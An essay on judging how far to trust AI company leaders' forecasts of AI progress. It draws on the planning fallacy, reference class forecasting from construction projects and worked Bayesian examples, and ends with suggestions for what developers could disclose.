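Inside information and shared assumptions would both change a new recruit's forecasts, but they should affect forecasts on different questions. A laboratory's employees know more than outsiders about its next model, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals will adopt AI or how Congress will vote. If a recruit's forecasts about hospitals or Congress also moved towards colleagues' views without becoming more accurate, shared assumptions would be the more likely cause.

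### The planning fallacy

People underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they have nothing to sell. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. They thought people concentrate on the steps of the project at hand and ignore how long similar projects have taken.

In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked university students when they would finish their final-year theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55, about 1.6 times as long. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had thought most likely. The students weren't trying to attract investors, so financial interest can't explain the error.

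Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, has found forecasting errors in the same direction where a lot of money is at stake. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28%. In a later study of 245 large dams, Flyvbjerg and others found that construction took on average 44% longer than planned.

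Flyvbjerg argued that most of the cost error in transport projects was deliberate, because promoters needed low figures to win approval and honest forecasters should have learned from their mistakes, yet forecasts had not improved in 70 years. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since the students Buehler studied also failed to learn from earlier work that had run late. And if governments approve the proposals that look cheapest, they will tend to pick those with accidentally underestimated costs, so the approved projects will overrun even if every promoter is honest.

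For AI, one sign of the planning fallacy would be that people are more optimistic about their own work than about the whole company's. There is a hint of this at Anthropic. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated a twofold speed-up for the company as a whole. Both figures could be right, because an engineer who writes the code for an experiment in an hour still has to wait for a training run, and many experiments lead nowhere. But an employee who forecast AGI from their own speed-up would pick a date much too early.

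A better test would compare a laboratory's private schedule for its next model with the date the model is finished. Investors never see that schedule, so staff have little reason to use it to impress them, and a delay would point to the planning fallacy. Managers might still have set an early date to make people work harder, but a record of what the engineers themselves expected would help to rule that out.

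Construction is an imperfect guide to AGI. Dam builders know what a finished dam looks like, whereas AI researchers may discover that they lack an important idea, which could make their delays longer. But unlike a half-finished dam, AI already does part of the work of its own development, which could make delays shorter. Some advances have also come earlier than insiders forecast.

### Whether early dates and alarm serve the companies

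The simplest argument against trusting insiders' forecasts is that insiders always profit from saying AGI is near. If so, those who most need outside money should give the earliest dates, and among the best-known leaders this is roughly true. Altman, Amodei and Musk have had to raise huge sums for their labs. Hassabis and LeCun, who gave later dates, worked for Google and Meta, which earn large profits from advertising. But five people are too few to establish a pattern, and Hassabis and LeCun also had scientific doubts about scaling.

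Forecasting an early date may attract investors, but the warnings that often come with it can hurt a developer's business. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how both companies had to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. By June, investors and executives were already complaining about ad hoc government decisions on who could use frontier models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The companies' warnings may not have caused those decisions, but they make such controls easier to justify.

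Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed the release of its model Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI presumably lost some sales, though it released the model the following month.

That August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR later suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company trying to exaggerate its progress would be unlikely to choose the weaker wording, though one trying to avoid regulation might.

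Critics reply that warnings about AI can also serve as advertising, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* gives an example. Around the time that two Anthropic writers warned that people could lose meaningful oversight of AI development, the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software. That disclosure could prompt a worried legislator to act, but it could also persuade a business to buy Claude.

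Companies can also ask for regulation in general while opposing particular rules. When laboratories called for someone to slow the race, the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that it is working on safeguards governments have yet to require. A company's position on a specific bill is better evidence of its sincerity than a general call for caution, because the bill would impose obligations on it.

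The argument that warnings are advertising fits some warnings better than others. Security teams will want to buy a model that can find flaws in any company's software, but they have a reason to avoid one that its developer can't reliably control. The employees who spoke to Mills were warning about control, days after Anthropic's shares began trading and while OpenAI was preparing to sell its own. Many of them probably owned shares that would lose value if investors believed them. Several also said that their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become, which is hard to read as a sales pitch.

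## How to discount an insider's forecast

Suppose that in December 2026 the head of a laboratory tells an interviewer that within ten months its AI will carry out month-long research projects by itself. The company is about to raise money. A reader can decide how far to believe this in seven steps, none of which requires inside information:

1. Write down the milestone and who will judge it.
2. Decide whether the statement is a belief, a target, a promise or a warning.
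3. Ask how likely the speaker would be to say it if it were false.
4. Apply a stretch factor from comparable past claims.
5. Combine the result with outsiders' forecasts.
6. Restate it as conditional forecasts, with and without a deliberate slowdown.
7. Record it and score it later.

The probabilities in this example are invented, but the stretch factor comes from real forecasts.

### Writing down the claim

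Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code shows why a forecast's wording matters. He did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it, and people have judged the forecast differently. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably treats it as a claim about Anthropic alone and still doubts that it came true. *2025 in AI predictions*, a public scorecard, marks it "False in the relevant sense" because the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), by a blogger who had saved the forecast for a year expecting to laugh at it, concludes that Amodei was wrong only in being too facile.

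The reader could restate the laboratory head's claim as "By the end of October 2027, the company's system completes at least half of a set of month-long machine-learning projects without human help, as judged by researchers outside the company." The speaker may object that this is stricter than what they meant, and it is much better to settle that disagreement now than after the deadline.

The next question to ask depends on the kind of statement. The laboratory head told an interviewer what they expected, so this is a public forecast. If it were an internal target, the reader would ask how often the company meets its targets. A promise in a prospectus would deserve more trust, and a date in a warning would apply only if people ignored the warning.

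### What the speaker would say anyway

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. It is simplest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

New odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the claim if it is true ÷ chance of hearing it if it is false)

Suppose that before reading an interview with the head of a laboratory, a reader gave a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by October 2027, based on the trend in test scores. The old odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If the milestone will arrive by then, the laboratory head will almost certainly predict it, say with a probability of 95%. But someone who is raising money might well make the same prediction even if the milestone won't arrive by then, say with a probability of 60%. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 60, or 1.58. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives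 new odds of 0.68, or a probability of about 40%.

To see the same result in whole numbers, imagine 100 laboratory heads in this position. Thirty will reach the milestone in time, and about 28 of them make the claim. Of the 70 who won't reach it in time, 42 also make the claim. In total, about 70 people make the claim, and about 28 of them, or 40%, are right.

The 60% includes honest mistakes as well as sales talk. A lab head who believes the forecast but can't predict what will happen ten months ahead will also make many false claims.

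Suppose the forecast comes instead from the head of a rival laboratory, who is also raising money and would rather investors didn't hear that a competitor is about to win. The rival might make the forecast 40% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the probability rises from 30% to 63%. The rival is less likely than the laboratory's own head to make the claim, but the claim is much better evidence when it comes from the rival.

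| What the reader hears | Chance if true | Chance if false | Probability, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim from a speaker who exaggerates often | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Claim from the laboratory head in the example | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Claim from a more careful speaker | 95% | 40% | 50% |
| Claim against the speaker's interest | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| No claim from the laboratory head | 5% | 40% | 5% |

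The last row shows that silence can be stronger evidence than speech. If the laboratory head would nearly always announce good news, hearing nothing suggests that there isn't any. This inference holds only if the speaker has no other reason to stay quiet. Lawyers often tell executives to say little before a share sale, and a company that fears regulation may prefer not to advertise its progress.

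If a speaker would make a claim whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim shouldn't change the listener's beliefs. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) proves that a speaker gains nothing on average by trying to persuade an audience when their interests are starkly opposed and the speaker can't prove anything more favorable than the audience already expects. The audience in this model fully understands the speaker's motives, which real investors may not. But the result gives honest developers a reason to offer evidence that outsiders can check.

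It can also be hard to tell whether a claim is against the speaker's interest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news that it had decided to delay its next model, even though a delay gives competitors time to catch up. One morning's trading doesn't show how the delay will affect the company in the long run, and Amodei could not have been sure how investors would react. But the rise is a reason not to assume that a call for caution is against the speaker's interest.

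Nobody has counted how often laboratory heads make such claims when they are false, so the 60% is a guess. Someone could improve on it by collecting a speaker's past claims and checking how many failed. Until then, trying several figures makes sense. In the first three rows of the table, the answer varies only from 34% to 50%, so the reader can conclude that the interview is modest evidence without knowing exactly how much the speaker exaggerates.

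### How late similar claims have been

The stretch factor belongs to an older method called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) illustrates it with a story about Kahneman, whose team was writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The team estimated that it needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert in curriculum development how long similar teams had taken from that point. The expert, who knew the history but had not thought of using it, recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years to finish, three to five times its estimate.

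In reference class forecasting, the forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds out how they turned out, and places the new project among them. Flyvbjerg used this method to calculate uplifts, which are percentages that planners add to an estimate to correct for optimism. The British government adopted his uplifts for transport projects in 2004. For a new road, planners add 15% to the estimated cost to have an even chance of staying within budget, or 32% to have an 80% chance. For a railway, they add 40% or 57% for the same chances.

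That October, reviewers applied these uplifts to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. With the official uplifts, the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £400 million for an 80% chance.

HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, also publishes uplifts for the length of a project. Its *Optimism Bias* gives a range of 10% to 54% for the category that includes software and "leading edge" projects. Planners must start with 54%, the average by which past projects overran the estimates made early in planning. With that uplift, the laboratory head's ten months would become a little over 15.

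But these projects had an agreed design, and nobody has yet built an AI that does month-long research by itself. Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on the method and found generally favourable but mixed results. They cite a proposal to estimate the cost of fusion power plants, which also have no predecessors, from other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

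The closest reference class for the laboratory head's forecast is probably other AI leaders' forecasts of what their systems would do within about a year. Todd's comparison gives these a stretch factor of one to three, so 10 months becomes 10 to 30 months, or October 2027 to June 2029.

This range has to fit with the 40% chance of on-time arrival from Bayes' rule. The stretch factor suggests how late the milestone might be in the other 60% of cases. Todd chose the range after seeing the results, so a cautious reader might expect only 80% of similar claims to come true within three times the stated period. That leaves a 40% chance of arrival by October 2027, a 40% chance between then and June 2029, and a 20% chance of a later date or never. The last 20% matters because a stretch factor calculated only from finished projects would leave out teams like the 40% that gave up on their curriculum.

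The weight an insider's date deserves depends on how well such dates have predicted outcomes. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends moving an estimate towards the average for comparable cases, and moving it further when predictions are less reliable. Suppose a leader forecasts a milestone in ten months, but comparable milestones took 20 months on average. If the correlation between leaders' forecasts and actual times were 0.8, the reader would move the estimate a fifth of the way towards the average, to 12 months. With a correlation of 0.2, the estimate would be 18 months.

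Which end of the range to plan for also depends on the decision, so discounting a forecast doesn't always mean planning for a later date. A company that needs the AI to cut its costs should plan for June 2029, because it loses money if the system is late. A regulator preparing safety tests should plan for October 2027, so that the tests are ready if the system arrives on time.

### Outsiders, slowdowns and scores

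The reader next looks for forecasts of the same milestone, or a similar one, by people with no stake in the company. Suppose they give it a 20% chance by October 2027 and a 50% chance by June 2029. Outsiders have recently predicted slower progress than occurred, so the reader might give their figures half as much weight as those based on the laboratory head's claim. The weighted averages are 33% and 70%.

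An outside forecaster with a good record on similar questions deserves more weight than a large panel that was asked about something else.

A reader can also make the mistake of counting outsiders twice. The starting figure of 30% came from test scores. If it had come from the outsiders, Bayes' rule would already have combined their view with the laboratory head's, and averaging the result with their forecast would give them too much weight. Some researchers who study construction costs do start with an outside view. They take the starting odds from a reference class of similar projects and use the details of the project as new evidence. In one simulation that Cantarelli and colleagues describe, this combination had smaller errors than either source alone.

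Next, the reader has to separate the forecast from the decisions that could change it. Here, a slowdown means a pause or legal limit that begins before October 2027 and sets research back by about a year. A pause like the one Lifland wants, to allow time to negotiate with China, could qualify. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would not, since Gould and Bostock estimate that it delays even superintelligence by only 37 days. If the reader gives a slowdown a 20% chance, the combined figures might split as follows.

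| Stage | By October 2027 | By June 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interview | 30% | – |
| After the interview, with the stretch factor | 40% | 80% |
| Combined with outsiders' forecasts | 33% | 70% |
| If there is no slowdown | 38% | 75% |
| If there is a slowdown | 13% | 50% |

The third-to-last row is the average of the last two, weighted 80% and 20%. The reader could also ask the laboratory head which row the original "ten months" belongs to. Most such forecasts assume that nobody slows down, and the head of a leading laboratory has some say in whether that is true.

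Boeken and colleagues mention that some Covid-19 forecasters avoided the problem by looking only a short way ahead, before new health measures could have much effect. An interviewer could likewise ask what the system's success rate on week-long projects will be in two months. The answer would be less interesting than a date for when it will manage month-long research, but it could be checked before a new law could interfere, and the result would help show how good the speaker's judgement is.

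Finally, the reader records the claim, the test and both sets of probabilities, and checks them in October 2027. If there has been a slowdown, only the 13% forecast counts. One result is weak evidence of whether the discount was right, but if the reader gives thirty such claims a 33% chance each and the discount is right, about ten should come true.

The laboratory head's claim also joins the reference class. If the system passes the test in March 2028, 15 months after the interview, the stretch factor is 1.5. If it still hasn't passed in October 2027, the reader should record the factor as "more than 1" rather than leave the claim out until the system passes. Otherwise, the class would contain only claims that came true quickly, and the reader would discount the next speaker's forecast too little.

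### How discounting goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to discount twice for the same bias. A suspicious reader might double the ten months because the speaker is selling shares, double it again because optimists join laboratories, and once more because people underestimate how long their own projects will take. That gives 80 months, or August 2033. But all of these biases had already contributed to the delay when leaders' past forecasts came true late, so the observed factor of one to three includes their combined effect and needs no further multiplication.

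HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows how British officials avoid this. In one example, planners add a £66 million uplift to a project expected to cost £100 million. They then find a specific risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. They cut the uplift to £36 million, because the other £30 million was there to cover that risk.

Planners can abuse the same rule. For HS2, a British high-speed railway, the government started with the highest recommended uplift and then reduced it step by step as it listed risks and planned how to deal with them. According to an LSE blog post, cutting the uplift on the basis of plans lets the optimism back in. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller uplift only if managers have evidence that they estimate much better than their colleagues did on earlier projects. By that standard, a laboratory head earns a smaller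 discount by meeting several dated, independently judged forecasts, not merely by having a convincing plan.

Speakers may also adapt to the discount by naming earlier dates. Cantarelli and colleagues cite similar warnings about construction, where project sponsors might submit lower estimates if they know officials will raise them. A stretch factor measured before the discount became common would then be too small.

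Another mistake is to count repeated claims as independent evidence. If five laboratory heads each made the claim in the example for independent reasons, the reader would multiply the odds by 1.58 five times, and the probability would rise from 30% to 81%. If four of them were repeating the first, it should rise only to 40%.

It can be hard to see when several publications rest on the same evidence. In November 2026, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) told Chinese readers about an AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive in 2027. The forecast relied mainly on METR's report on Anthropic, for which METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Someone who read the article, the forecast and the report would therefore have seen mostly one company's data. A week later, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported that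 experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. Before treating their view as further confirmation, a reader should find out whether the same report had persuaded them.

Stretch factors also go out of date. METR combined the results of many tests into one score and estimated that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's internal models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Suppose milestones used to take twice as long as leaders forecast, so that a forecast of ten months meant 20. If the milestone depends on the same abilities as the tests, 20 months of progress at the old speed would now take about ten and a half, and the old factor would be almost twice as large as it should be. METR's estimate is uncertain, and under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the same progress could take anywhere from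 7 to 18 months.

This correction is right only if the speaker based the ten months on the old speed. A laboratory head who has watched the acceleration from inside has probably allowed for it, and may have assumed it will continue. In that case the forecast already reflects the faster progress, and the old factor could still apply.

Officials face the same problem with construction. Britain's Department for Transport commissioned new research to update its uplifts, the amounts it adds to estimates to correct for optimism, and published the resulting curves in its *TAG* workbook. *Planning for the planning fallacy* adds that uplifts differ by country, field and type of project. A correction based on forecasts about programming should therefore not be applied to forecasts about medicine or employment, where AI has to fit in with people and institutions as well as pass tests. For example, Hinton's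 five-year forecast about radiologists is still unfulfilled after more than ten years.

Dismissing insiders altogether is the opposite mistake to believing every claim. Ignoring the laboratory head would mean staying at 30%, which does little harm in a single case. But some sceptics go further and treat an early date from a chief executive as a sign that the event is far away. Under Bayes' rule, that makes sense only if executives are more likely to make such claims when the claims are false than when they are true. A strong motive to exaggerate isn't enough, because a company with a real breakthrough has at least as much reason to announce it.

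Anyone who dismissed insiders' forecasts would have predicted AI progress poorly in 2025 and 2026. When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype, but he had underestimated the pace. In October, his forecast that AI would reliably complete six-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 seemed on track. Most of the panel had expected tasks about half that length.

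Discounting forecasts too heavily does harm in construction as well. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasting would have stopped some dams that turned out to be worth less than they cost, but also some good ones. Likewise, a government that discounts every early date for AI will avoid some needless alarms but will be unprepared when one of the dates is right.

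### What developers could disclose

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if developers published a little more. The easiest improvement, which would reveal no trade secrets, would be to state forecasts in a form that others can score. The laboratory head who said "within ten months" could name the test and who will judge it, and give one probability for October 2027 if nobody slows down and another if somebody does.

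Readers could use a list of the company's past forecasts and their results to calculate its own stretch factor, instead of borrowing one. In *The Green Book 2026* (2026), HM Treasury already asks public bodies to measure the average difference between their predictions and the results, and to base their adjustments on it. Laboratories could do the same for their internal schedules and publish each schedule a year or two after it was written, when competitors could no longer learn much from it. The list would have to include every forecast, not just the successful ones.

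Speakers could also disclose how many shares they hold and when they have sold any. This would help readers judge which claims are against the speaker's interest, though it wouldn't show whether a forecast was sincere.

The evidence behind a forecast is the hardest part to disclose. METR concluded that changes in the growth of computing power for training could not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. If the outside evaluators that Amodei has proposed could also see internal forecasts, they could report whether the date a chief executive gives in public matches the one the company uses for planning, without revealing the plan or the reasons for it.

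Disclosure could make forecasts worse in some ways. If staff know that outsiders will read an internal schedule, they may write it for those readers and share their real expectations only in conversation. Flyvbjerg suggests professional or even criminal penalties for people who consistently produce misleading forecasts of public projects. Such penalties might stop a laboratory head from exaggerating, but the safest response for the head would be to give no dates. Unlike railway promoters, AI developers don't have to submit an estimate to get their money, so investors or governments would have to require forecasts before they could usefully punish misleading ones.
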